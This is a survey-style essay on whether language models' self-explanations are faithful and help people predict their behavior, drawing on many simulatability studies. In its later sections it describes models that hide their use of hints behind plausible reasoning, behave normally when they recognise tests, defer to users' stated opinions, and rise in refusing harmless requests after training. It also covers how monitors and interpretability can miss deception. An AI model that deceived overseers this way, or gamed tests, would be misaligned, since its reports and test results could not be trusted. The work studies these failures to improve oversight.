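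Outputs alone can't fully settle whether an explanation is faithful, because two different processes can produce the same outputs. To infer the process from the outputs, we would have to assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption. Other tests of faithfulness have similar problems. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they use proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) notes that many of these proxies examine only text and behavior. Researchers can also intervene on a model's internal activity, but the results can depend heavily on the type of intervention and the metric they choose.

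### Three views of the relationship

Chen and colleagues regard simulatability as a special case of faithfulness. They note that earlier researchers usually measured faithfulness by whether a black-box model could predict the task model's outputs from its explanations. Simulatability adds the requirement that the predictor be a person. On this view, an explanation that lets people predict a model's outputs is faithful by definition. The false bail explanation would therefore count as faithful if the test used ordinary records. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition avoids this conclusion because it concerns the process behind the output. It seems better for anyone who wants to know whether a model discriminates.

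Mayne and colleagues also want to know about a model's true reasoning, but they go too far in describing an NSG of 1 as "perfectly faithful", since an explanation could also score 1 by citing a feature that is perfectly correlated with the one the model used. Unlike faithfulness, the NSG also depends on who is predicting. Sia and colleagues raised the same objection to earlier metrics that use a separate model to check explanations. Mayne and colleagues' five simulators largely agreed on how to rank the 18 models, with a Kendall's W of 0.75 (0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings), so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single NSG.

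*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* repeats Chen and colleagues' definition but uses simulatability to measure usefulness, as do Poché and colleagues. Their claim is more modest because it doesn't require any inference about the model's internal process.

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that even faithfulness isn't enough. They distinguish causal attribution, which identifies the chain of events that produced an output, from social attribution, the intention people read into that chain. Their main example is a two-part system in which a selector picks words from a text and a predictor labels the text using only those words. Many researchers accept the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor received nothing else.

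Suppose a reviewer enjoys a film about the history of Iran but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it chooses the negative label. But it has also learned to select the words people would highlight, so it passes only "disappointed" to the predictor, which outputs "negative". The explanation correctly identifies the predictor's input, but a reader will assume that "disappointed" was the reason for the label. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" flips the label to positive, which the reader would not have expected.

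A selector could even encode the label in the positions of the selected words. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier to predict the outputs of such systems from the positions alone. For one system, the classifier matched the system's output on 69% of film reviews, where guessing would give 50%. This doesn't prove that the system's own predictor used the positions, but nothing in the training prevented it.

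Hase and colleagues write that simulatability mainly captures causal attribution. That may be true of a machine simulator trained on thousands of explanations, because it could learn to decode them. People have to rely on what an explanation appears to mean, so a test with human simulators also measures whether the model behaves as they expect after reading the explanation. An explanation that is accurate but easy to misread would do badly on this test.

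### Swapping explanations between models

Mayne and colleagues considered whether any sensible explanation would help a simulator, even if it didn't describe the model. Explanations had made their simulators less likely to predict a change in the model's answer that didn't happen, and a good argument for the original answer might do this just by making that answer seem more secure.

To test this, they replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the same question. They used three models from each family:

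| Model family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations | Difference in points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

Models' own explanations helped more in every family, but other models' explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the same NSG. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on a model having special knowledge of itself.

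In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised how briefly the employee had worked there, while Sonnet cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. For a similar employee with more education and longer service, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet didn't. All five simulators predicted both answers correctly when given each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

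Faithful explanations may account for more than the remaining 5% to 12% of the gain. If two models both diagnose heart disease mainly from chest pain, an accurate explanation by either will help people predict the other. The gain that survives the swap could come from such shared criteria or from arguments that merely make the original answer seem more secure. Scoring only the related questions on which the two models disagree would help separate these possibilities, because the same criteria, applied in the same way, can't produce both answers.

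The difference also depends on which model wrote the replacement explanations. When Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations only between GPT-5.2 and Sonnet, NSG fell by 3.4 to 8.9 points, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. The largest fall, for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, was more than a quarter of its NSG, though the estimate is imprecise (4.5 to 13.2 points). According to the paper's text, the simulators in the main comparison came from outside both models' families, but a formula in the appendix excludes only the family of the model that wrote the explanation. If the formula is right, the two NSG columns come from different mixes of simulators, which could account for some of the small differences between them.

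Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage of self-explanations to privileged self-knowledge. The advantage can't come only from private reasoning written before answering, because the Gemma models, which don't write any, also had it. But a model doesn't have to observe its own processing to explain itself better than another model would. A manager who believes that long-serving employees rarely leave will use length of service both to predict who will stay and to justify the prediction, without any special insight into their own thinking. A model's general beliefs could shape its answers and explanations in the same way. Some training experiments also give reason to doubt the self-knowledge account.

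Mayne and colleagues go further and conclude that self-explanations contain information that can't be derived from a model's inputs and outputs. The swap doesn't test this, because the other models were justifying their own answers and hadn't studied the task model, whose explanations theirs replaced. A fairer comparison would be to show another model many of the task model's outputs and ask it to explain them.

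### Explanations that people find convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings of explanations can't measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. Collecting ratings is much easier than running simulation tests, but ratings measure plausibility, which might still be related to how much an explanation helps people predict the model's outputs.

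Hase and Bansal asked their students to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and the composite of four methods had the highest average ratings on both film reviews and income records, but the composite didn't clearly improve students' predictions on either, and LIME clearly did so only on income records. In the counterfactual tests, the estimated difference in the chance of a correct prediction between explanations rated 5 and those rated 4 had an interval of −2.9 to +5.2 percentage points on film reviews and −2.6 to +5.3 on income records.

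These intervals include zero but don't rule out a useful relationship. If each extra rating point added 5 percentage points, people's predictions would be correct about 20 percentage points more often with an explanation they rated 6 than with one they rated 2. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that they haven't shown there is no association. Their analysis also compares ratings with whether a prediction was right, not with whether the explanation improved it.

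Chen and colleagues had people rate the plausibility of four explanations for each question. The explanations came from two GPT models, which explained themselves either before or after answering. Within each set of four, the correlation between plausibility and precision averaged only 0.012. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at 0.388, so Chen and colleagues argue that noise can't explain the result.

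Like the plausibility ratings, the precision scores were noisy. On the general-knowledge task, each explanation had about six usable questions. If an explanation's true precision is 80%, its score on six questions will typically be off by about 16 points, which is more than the differences between the four kinds of explanation. The explanations may also have been too similar in quality. Justifications of answers that a model had rejected were far less precise, and people would presumably find many of them less plausible too. The result is good evidence that people can't use plausibility to choose between competent explanations, but it doesn't show that plausibility is never informative.

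In their study of leakage, Hase and colleagues collected 902 ratings of explanations on a five-point scale. People gave higher ratings when T5, the machine simulator, could predict the output from the explanation alone. The difference was 0.21 points on CommonsenseQA and 0.27 on SNLI, the strongest relationship they found. Ratings had no clear relationship with whether an explanation improved T5's prediction. Raters may have liked good reasons, which often imply the answer, so we can't conclude that they valued leakage itself. T5 also responded differently from people to many explanations, so we can't tell from this study whether the highly rated ones would have helped a human simulator.

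These results matter for training. Developers often train language models to produce responses that people approve of, and Chen and colleagues warn that this may not make explanations more precise. Jacovi and Goldberg object to pursuing plausibility at all, since someone reading an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that what people find plausible depends on their expertise. A patient might accept a technical explanation of a diagnosis even if a doctor would recognise the explanation as flawed.

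*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), by contrast, found a positive correlation between faithfulness and plausibility, though in a small sample. It measured faithfulness by intervening on models' internal activity and used GPT-4o to rate plausibility. This result doesn't necessarily contradict Chen and colleagues, because they compared explanations of the same question, while this study compared models. Larger models tended to give better explanations, so plausibility might help identify a better model without helping anyone decide which of its explanations to believe.

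## Training models to give explanations that aid prediction

If people's ratings are a poor guide to useful explanations, developers could train the explainer for simulatability instead. The explainer would then learn to produce whatever makes a simulator's predictions more accurate, even if it doesn't describe the model any better.

### Early attempts

When Hase and colleagues introduced LAS, their leakage-adjusted score, they also tried to train for it. LAS counts right and wrong predictions, which gives training no gradient to follow, so they used a substitute. A T5 task model and a T5 simulator trained together, and each explanation *e* of an output *y* earned

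reward = α·*p*(*y* | *x*, *e*) − (1 − α)·*p*(*y* | *e*)

Here *p* is the probability the simulator assigns to the task model's output, and α sets the balance between the two terms. An explanation that only states the output raises both probabilities, so the second term cancels some or all of the reward.

Reinforcement learning on this reward was unstable. Another version used the logarithms of the same probabilities and approximate gradients, but only one of its four changes in LAS was statistically significant, a rise from −15.83 to −10.08 on SNLI for the system that explains without seeing its answer. Even this gain may not come from the new objective, because retraining the same system from another random starting point had changed its score by more. The penalty did seem to reduce leakage. For one system on CommonsenseQA, the share of leaking explanations fell from 86% to 75%.

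In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) trained an explainer to pick a few words from a text and a simulator to recover a classifier's output from those words. The two models could easily have learned a code, such as "the" for positive reviews and "of" for negative ones. To prevent this, the researchers banned very common words, hid the classifier's output from the explainer most of the time, and also trained the explainer to predict the classifier's internal activity.

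On film reviews, the explainer sent fewer than three words on average. From these words, the machine simulator recovered 98.5% of the classifier's outputs and people recovered 96.75%. On SNLI, where the simulator also saw one of the two sentences in full, the machine recovered 93.5% and people only 58%. People recovered about 66% to 73% with words chosen by three other methods for the same classifier, so training had apparently made the explanations worse for people, even though it had made them better for the machine.

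Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, report that earlier explainers of this kind sometimes chose only punctuation or common words to signal the output. They turned to the test that Pruthi and colleagues had designed, in which a student model sees explanations during training but not when it predicts new outputs. This creates two nested problems:

- The student adjusts its own parameters to imitate the task model's outputs and to match the explainer's highlights.
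- The explainer adjusts its highlights so that a student trained on them makes fewer errors on other inputs, where it sees no highlights.

Training a new student from scratch after every adjustment to the explainer would take far too long, so the student and the explainer are updated in turn, in small steps. The task model never changes. Its attention heads are parts of the network that each give their own weights to the words. The explainer combines these heads and learns how much each should count.

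With 1,000 film reviews, students matched 83.4% of the classifier's outputs without explanations, 85.7% with the best untuned method and 92.6% with the tuned highlights. On images, tuning beat the best untuned method by less than a point, and on one test with translations an untuned method did slightly better. The tuned highlights were also closer than the untuned ones to the words people had marked as reasons, but nobody tested whether they helped people predict the classifier's outputs. The tuned highlights may also have taught students to judge reviews better, which would raise their agreement with a classifier that is right 91% of the time.

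### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts apply the idea to the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. Their method, Counterfactual Simulation Training, has five steps:

1. A program pairs each question with a related one. In one version, the first question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the second is the same question without it. In the other, a language model writes a generic variation.
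2. The task model answers both questions, and the program keeps its reasoning on the first.
3. A simulator reads the first question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the answer to the second question. It also makes a prediction without the reasoning, as a baseline.
4. If the reasoning led to a wrong prediction, an untrained copy of the task model rewrites it, for example to admit that the cue affected the answer. The program accepts the first rewrite that lets the simulator predict correctly, and gives up after ten attempts.
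5. The task model trains on the results. The program then returns to the second step, for up to six rounds.

For a question *x*, let *r*⁺ and *y*⁺ be reasoning and an answer that passed the test, and *r*⁻ and *y*⁻ a pair that failed. Leaving out a small constant for numerical stability, training minimises

loss = −*R*·log *p*(*r*⁺, *y*⁺ | *x*) − 0.4·*R*·log(1 − *p*(*r*⁻, *y*⁻ | *x*))

This makes the successful text more likely and the failed text less likely. The weight *R* is larger when the reasoning corrected or spoiled the simulator's prediction. On questions with cues, rewriting took two hours to reach a score that took reinforcement learning alone more than ten hours.

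The simulator's score balances accuracy on changed and unchanged answers. With cues, training raised this score on gpt-oss-120b by about 35 points on general-knowledge questions and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets. On SNLI, the simulator detected 12% of the changed answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. Prompting helped much less than training. For a Qwen model, the best prompt described the test and raised the score by 11 points, compared with 36 for training.

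In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model noted her opinion but gave other reasons for agreeing. (The paper states that the opinion went unmentioned, but the reasoning it prints mentions it.) After training, the model argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its answer to fit her view. It still deferred to her, but a simulator could now predict that it would answer differently without her stated opinion.

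The gain on generic variations was only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets the simulator's accuracy rose because the answers had become easier to predict, with or without the reasoning. Accuracy fell slightly on general-knowledge questions. Neither training on cues nor training on generic variations improved results on the other.

Training also failed on cues that argue against an answer. Hase and Potts trained a Qwen model on four such cues, including a comment that marks an option as incorrect. The model learned the training examples perfectly, but its score on new questions rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues that argue for an answer. Hase and Potts suspect that language models handle negation badly.

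A further experiment suggests why the generic gains were so small. Hase and Potts moved the cue to the second question, so the model had to describe how it would respond to a cue it hadn't seen. It could only guess which cue to discuss, and a remark about hidden comments doesn't help a simulator predict how the model will respond to a professor's opinion. The training seems to work best when the model can see which feature of the question needs explaining. The resulting skill is useful for catching known kinds of influence, but it is much narrower than a general ability to explain one's own answers.

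### Training on the results of experiments

In an August 2026 study, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the findings of AI agents that had investigated odd behavior by editing prompts. One training target was a yes-or-no prediction of whether a particular edit would change the model's behavior. The other was an open-ended explanation that listed the likely causes, the edits that supported each one and the hypotheses that had failed. In the randomNum case, for example, the explanation gave the parameter names as the likely cause and cited the effect of changing them. Karvonen and colleagues did not reward explanations for helping a simulator.

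Qwen3-8B was trained on investigations by Claude Opus, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on investigations it had run on itself. Prediction training improved both models' performance on new investigations, on conversations from another source, and on questions with planted cues, which the training data hadn't targeted. On the new investigations, they were about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the same conversations.

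Training on explanations gave mixed results. When a cue has been planted, a good explanation should attribute the answer to the cue only if removing it would change the answer. The larger model's accuracy at this rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model didn't improve. When users had stated an opinion, the smaller model attributed its answer to that opinion about 1% of the time before training. After training, it did so about equally often whether the opinion had changed the answer (84% of cases) or not (82%).

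Karvonen and colleagues also gave the explanations to five simulators, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Explanations from the untrained models didn't help. Those from the trained models helped the weak simulators but made the strong ones less accurate, because the explanations confidently named specific edits that were often wrong.

Suppose a model's explanations lead anyone who follows them to predict correctly 65% of the time. A simulator that would be right 55% of the time without them gains 10 percentage points, while one that would be right 80% of the time loses 15. A developer who tested only the weaker simulator would conclude that the training had worked. Training against a weak simulator could therefore reward explanations that make better-informed readers less accurate.

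The study also tested whether a model has privileged knowledge of itself. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained to predict their own behavior from 23,944 examples, and each was also trained on the other's examples. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model did. Mayne and colleagues' swap experiment had found a small advantage for self-explanations, but the other models in that experiment hadn't been trained on the task model's behavior. The new result covers yes-or-no predictions, not explanations, and Karvonen and colleagues note that another team found a self-advantage with the same two models on planted cues. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more varied tasks may need more training data before an advantage appears.

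### Higher scores without better descriptions

The clearest form of cheating is a private code, in which an explainer and a simulator that train together settle on signals that mean nothing to anyone else. This may have happened in Treviso and Martins's SNLI experiment. A private code is a fault whenever someone needs to know the model's reasons, even if only a machine will read the explanation, because the apparent reason may be irrelevant. Hase and Potts reduce the risk by using a simulator that doesn't train with the task model, but the task model could still learn to exploit patterns in that simulator's predictions.

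An experimenter can look for a code by testing the explanations on people and on simulators that weren't used in training. A gap between people's and machines' accuracy isn't enough to show that there is a code. Hase and colleagues found that people were better at predicting human answers from explanations and T5 was better at predicting models' answers, with an average difference of about 13 points. They warned that joint training might widen this gap, so the experimenter should measure it before and after training. Paraphrasing the explanations would be another check, since it should remove a code based on punctuation or odd word choices but keep a stated reason.

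Testing with people doesn't rule out leakage. Treviso and Martins's participants may have done so well on film reviews because a word like "awful" reveals the output. That is a fault if the explanation is supposed to convey more than the output. Experimenters can check for leakage by withholding explanations during the test, as Fernandes and colleagues did, or by comparing the explanations with ones that only state the output.

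Leakage is harder to judge in Counterfactual Simulation Training. In the doughnut example, the model's reasoning practically states what it would answer without the cue, so the simulator only has to copy that answer. But the statement is true of how the model would behave, and a reader would want to know it. It becomes a problem only if we take it as evidence that the model can explain its answers more generally. We could test that by asking about a change the reasoning doesn't mention, such as the user holding the opposite opinion.

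A model can also make its explanation more accurate by changing its behavior to match. In most cases where the reasoning corrects a simulator's prediction, a cue changed the model's answer, which simulators rarely expect. Giving these cases more weight in training teaches the model to report the cue's influence, but also to follow the cue. Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5 because higher values can make cues influence more answers. The score could then improve while the model became more susceptible to cues.

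*Self-CTRL* deliberately changes behavior. A panel of eight copies of the model, prompted with conflicting moral views, judges whether a response follows the model's stated rule. Training can then adjust the rule, the response or both. Adjusting the rules raised the NSG from −9% to 81%, while adjusting the responses gave −29%.

In one example, the model's stated rule was that it would not promote discrimination. But when a user asked about minority candidates in particular, it offered to look through applicants' personal statements for signs of poor "cultural fit". After training on the rules, it still agreed to help, but its stated rule now prohibited only severe harms, such as instructions for making explosives. The new rule described the same bad behavior more accurately, so a developer could use it to see what needed fixing. After training on the responses, the model refused the request.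 Across a standard set of harmful requests, the share of requests that succeeded fell from 15% to 0.5%.

Changing behavior to fit an explanation is therefore a fault if the aim was to describe an existing model, but it can be an improvement if the stated rule is a good one. A model that says it refuses every request, and does, is perfectly consistent but useless. In early versions of *Self-CTRL*, models often stated the rule "be safe" for every kind of request, which is too vague to predict much. *Self-CTRL* then asked for specific criteria and penalised unnecessary refusals, but refusals of harmless requests still rose from 1% to 10% after training on responses. The method also gave little benefit for Qwen3-8B, which refused so few requests that vague and precise rules scored about the same, so a test of a refusal rule has to include requests that the model refuses.

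An experimenter can detect changed behavior by comparing the model's outputs on ordinary inputs before and after training, and by checking whether the no-explanation baseline has risen. Karvonen and colleagues tried to prevent such changes by penalizing the model for departing from its original responses in ordinary conversations. Qwen3-8B then behaved almost exactly as it had before training, although the penalty didn't make its predictions about itself more accurate. Developers could use the same penalty to add explanation training as a last step without changing how the model responds to ordinary users.

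## Systems that exceed human ability or deceive

Most of the task models so far did things that people can also do, such as judging a film review, but some chess programs beat every human player. Anyone who could predict all of such a program's moves could play them, so an explanation that made this possible would have to turn its reader into a superhuman chess player. People will therefore do badly on a full simulation test of the program, however good its explanations are.

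Deception causes the opposite problem, misleadingly high test scores. A system might behave and explain itself normally on every input anyone tests, then do something else later.

### Weaker things to predict

People can often predict something about an output without predicting the output itself. For example, they can predict that Stockfish, a chess program, will win without foreseeing its moves. A commenter on Nanda's post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) makes this point, and adds that Stockfish can only move pieces, while a far more general system might win by editing the file that records the board. "It will win" would be correct in both cases, so the prediction has to concern something that matters to the user, such as whether the system will follow the rules.

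*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that overseeing a smarter system is hard because the overseer cannot obtain ground truth. Simulation tests partly avoid this problem, because the correct answer is whatever the system does. An experimenter can score the prediction that a chess system will move its queen without knowing whether the move is good. But scoring the prediction that code the system writes will contain no hidden flaw requires someone who could find the flaw.

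A simulator can also choose between candidates, such as the system's real move and a decoy. Choosing is easier than producing the move, but the score depends heavily on the decoy, because any competent player can reject an absurd one.

*The limited upside of interpretability* raises a more basic limit, which is that some systems are computationally irreducible. No one can work out what such a system will do without following every step, whereas astronomers can calculate the earth's position millions of years ahead without doing so. If a model is irreducible, no explanation short enough to read will let people predict its exact output, though they may still be able to predict some property of it.

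### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's moves

AlphaZero is a superhuman chess program that learned by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether top players could learn from it. They searched its internal activity for concepts and kept those that contained information missing from human games and that another program could learn from examples. They then picked positions to illustrate each concept.

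Four grandmasters, all rated above 2600, first chose moves in some of these positions. They then saw AlphaZero's move in each position and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

In one of the first positions, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked a black pawn into advancing, and then pulled it back to that square. The pawn's advance exposed the black king enough for White to give up a queen later and still stand better. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move clever. The grandmaster had matched none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four positions for the concept, but matched its moves in two of the four new positions.

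| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero before | Matched AlphaZero after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages come from very few positions. The first three grandmasters had 12 in each phase and the fourth had 16, so the fourth's improvement amounts to a single position. Together, the four went from 13 matches to 24, out of 52 positions in each phase.

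The study also had no control group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so practice or easier positions in the last phase could explain some of the improvement. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty may have varied.

However, the scores may understate how well the players could predict AlphaZero. In the last phase, they often mentioned its move in their comments and then chose another. A player who correctly predicted AlphaZero's move but preferred a different one got no credit for the prediction. Asking players for both their own move and the move they expected from AlphaZero would have separated prediction from playing style.

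The experiment gives some evidence that experts can learn part of what a superhuman system has learned. But the players were among the best in the world, and even after seeing AlphaZero's calculations they matched fewer than half of its moves in positions chosen to be unfamiliar. People would presumably learn less from a system in a field they haven't mastered.

### Predicting the parts of a network

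People who can't predict a whole system might still predict one of its parts. In an image network, a unit is a part that responds strongly to some images and weakly to others. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed ten people example images for a unit and asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

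Some of the examples were feature visualizations, synthetic images that a program adjusts step by step to increase the unit's response. People were right 82% of the time with these images and 92% of the time with real photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline. Without examples, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts on these networks did no better than lay people.

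The questions were easy, because the two photographs were among those that activated the unit most and least. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a harder, counterfactual task. They covered a different square in each of two copies of a photograph and asked online workers, 50 in each condition, which copy would activate the unit more. Workers were right 60% of the time without examples and 66% to 67% with any kind of example. If feature visualizations isolate what causes a unit to respond, as their supporters believe, they should have helped more than photographs here, but they didn't.

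Larger networks haven't made this easier. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time, and the units of the newest networks were no easier to predict than those of a network almost a decade old. Accuracy fell sharply when people had to choose between less extreme photographs. The largest network had only 89 million parameters, so we can't extrapolate far, but the results give no reason to expect that scale alone will help.

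Human experiments can cover only a tiny fraction of a large network. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, therefore used GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator, in three steps:

1. GPT-4 sees texts marked with how strongly a neuron in GPT-2, an older language model, responded to each part, and describes what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 uses the description to predict the neuron's responses.
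3. A program scores the description by how closely the predicted responses match the real ones.

OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in the model and scored the explanations. They reported that the vast majority scored poorly and that GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's. Scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its explanations, and when a more capable model wrote the explanations.

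Explanations with high scores could still be inaccurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the 0.6% of neurons whose explanations GPT-4 had rated highest. When an explanation implied that a neuron would activate, the neuron did so only 64% of the time.

EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with later methods, compared with about $200,000 with earlier ones. The lower cost makes it practical to describe a whole network, but the descriptions may still be wrong. GPT-4 was far more capable than the model it explained. If a system were more capable than any other, only a weaker model or the system itself could explain it, and people may have reason to distrust the system's account of itself.

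Accurate descriptions of a model's parts may not help anyone predict its overall behavior. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, the three tools that did not help simulators all describe a language model's internal activity in words. The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the feature of the prompt that an edit would change and the behavior in question, but seldom connected them. For one tool, an AI judge found a statement that the feature caused the behavior in only 0.6% of the cases where it did.

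### A departure on one input in 10,000

Suppose a system behaves as its explanations suggest on every input except 1 in 10,000, where it does something harmful. An experimenter tests it on 2,000 random inputs. The chance that the test includes at least one harmful case is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

About four times out of five, the test includes no harmful case. The experimenter would need about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of including one. If the system handles a million inputs a day after release, it will do something harmful about 100 times a day.

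Even if the test includes a harmful case, it will hardly affect the score. One wrong prediction in 2,000 lowers accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. A simulator that is right 80% of the time makes 400 mistakes, and nothing distinguishes this one from the others. The simulatability gain won't change if the simulator expects normal behavior both with and without the explanation, because it will be wrong in both conditions.

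An average counts a harmless surprise and a disaster as one error each. It also describes only the kind of inputs the experimenter sampled. If none of 2,000 sampled inputs leads to harm, the experimenter can be 95% confident only that the rate of harm on inputs of that kind is below about 1 in 670. A worst-case guarantee must cover every input, so a sample can support one only with an assumption about how the system behaves on the inputs that weren't sampled.

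Mayne, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their positive results are average-case and want to repeat the test on datasets about AI alignment. Their original datasets gave the models no obvious reason to deceive.

### When a system recognises the test

The 18% figure holds only if the system treats test inputs like any others. If it recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves normally on those, the chance that 2,000 inputs reveal a harmful case falls to about 2%. If it does this on every test, the chance is zero, however many inputs are tried.

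Nanda writes that models can already tell when someone is evaluating them. According to *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the central challenge is that there is no safe and direct way to test an advanced AI's motivations. The most informative test would give the system a real opportunity to do serious harm. Because that is too dangerous, testers have to use an imitation that the system may recognise.

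Researchers can try to interfere with this recognition. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) discussed Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could notice evaluations. In that work, simple steering (directly changing the model's internal activity) worked better than more complex methods. An experimenter could run the same simulation test with and without such steering. If the system became less predictable when it no longer seemed to recognize the test, that would be a warning, though steering might also disturb its behavior in other ways.

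A well-chosen edit can expose some deceptive explanations. In *Believe it or Not* (2026), Singhal and Kumar trained a small model to use hints in multiple-choice questions and hide this behind plausible reasoning. The model was 98% accurate with hints and 38% without, but its reasoning never mentioned them. If the questions were the same in both conditions, removing the hints must have changed at least 60% of the answers. A simulator that relied on the reasoning would predict almost no changes, so it would do very badly on this test. But an experimenter who doesn't know what a system is hiding has to guess which edit to make, and one who never thought to remove the hints would find nothing wrong.

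### Whether prediction is the right target for safety

One argument for making prediction the target is that people need to know what a system will do in situations nobody has tested. Mills and colleagues say an explanation is faithful and complete only if it makes behavior on new inputs predictable. A method that fails this test is therefore a poor basis for a safety decision, even if its explanations look convincing. Hase writes in *Research Statement* that simulation tests showed several popular methods did not improve people's causal understanding of even small networks.

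Hase and Potts add, in a history of monitoring on the Stanford AI Lab blog, that models that are right for the right reasons generalise more predictably, so people who can check a model's reasoning need to test it on fewer inputs. This is plausible for an honest system, but the reasoning that people check in a deceptive one may not be what produces its behavior, in which case checking it would not reduce the testing needed. In a 2021 Alignment Forum review of 70 papers, Hase and Shen had already asked for more research on how models might hide information from explanation methods, deliberately or by accident.

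Others hope to avoid the problem by looking inside the system. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that people can currently find ways to trick a model into misbehaving only by trial and error, and that looking inside might let them block all such tricks systematically. A related argument is that a deceptive system can easily say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal processes would be much harder.

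Nanda used to accept this argument but now doubts that either approach can offer high reliability against a system far more capable than people. The tools for looking inside a model make errors of their own, and a researcher who finds no mechanism for deception may have missed it. Nanda asks whether ruling out such a mechanism would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model.

One commenter replied that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, leaving out any deception hidden in the rest. Another agreed in principle but estimated that existing explanations account for only 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of a model they address. A third cited a strategic deception detector, based on a model's internal activity, that was 95% to 99% accurate. Nanda answered that it would be shocking if such detectors exceeded 99% accuracy on new generations of models in unfamiliar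 situations.

The 2026 results from Karvonen and colleagues give some support to this caution. The kinds of tools they tested had helped in earlier auditing games, where researchers train a model to hide a quirk and an auditor tries to find it. In the 2026 tests, the tools didn't help with behavior that nobody had planted. The tasks differed, so the results don't show that the tools would miss real deception, but success with planted quirks is only weak evidence that the tools would detect it.

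Nanda still wants to use both approaches, because they can fail in different ways and several imperfect checks make deception riskier for the system. One such check is monitoring the system's reasoning during use, which covers rare inputs that a test would miss. But when harmful cases are rare, even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches all 100 harmful cases among a million inputs and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. It will produce about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 will be real.

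*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes a different check, which is to find an explanation for a behavior and then test, for each new input, whether the behavior is happening for that reason. If this worked, it would flag an output that looked normal but had an unusual cause, even if nobody had seen that cause in testing. ARC considers every step very difficult. It sees the main risk in finding explanations that are specific enough, because it has no simple reason to expect that this is feasible.
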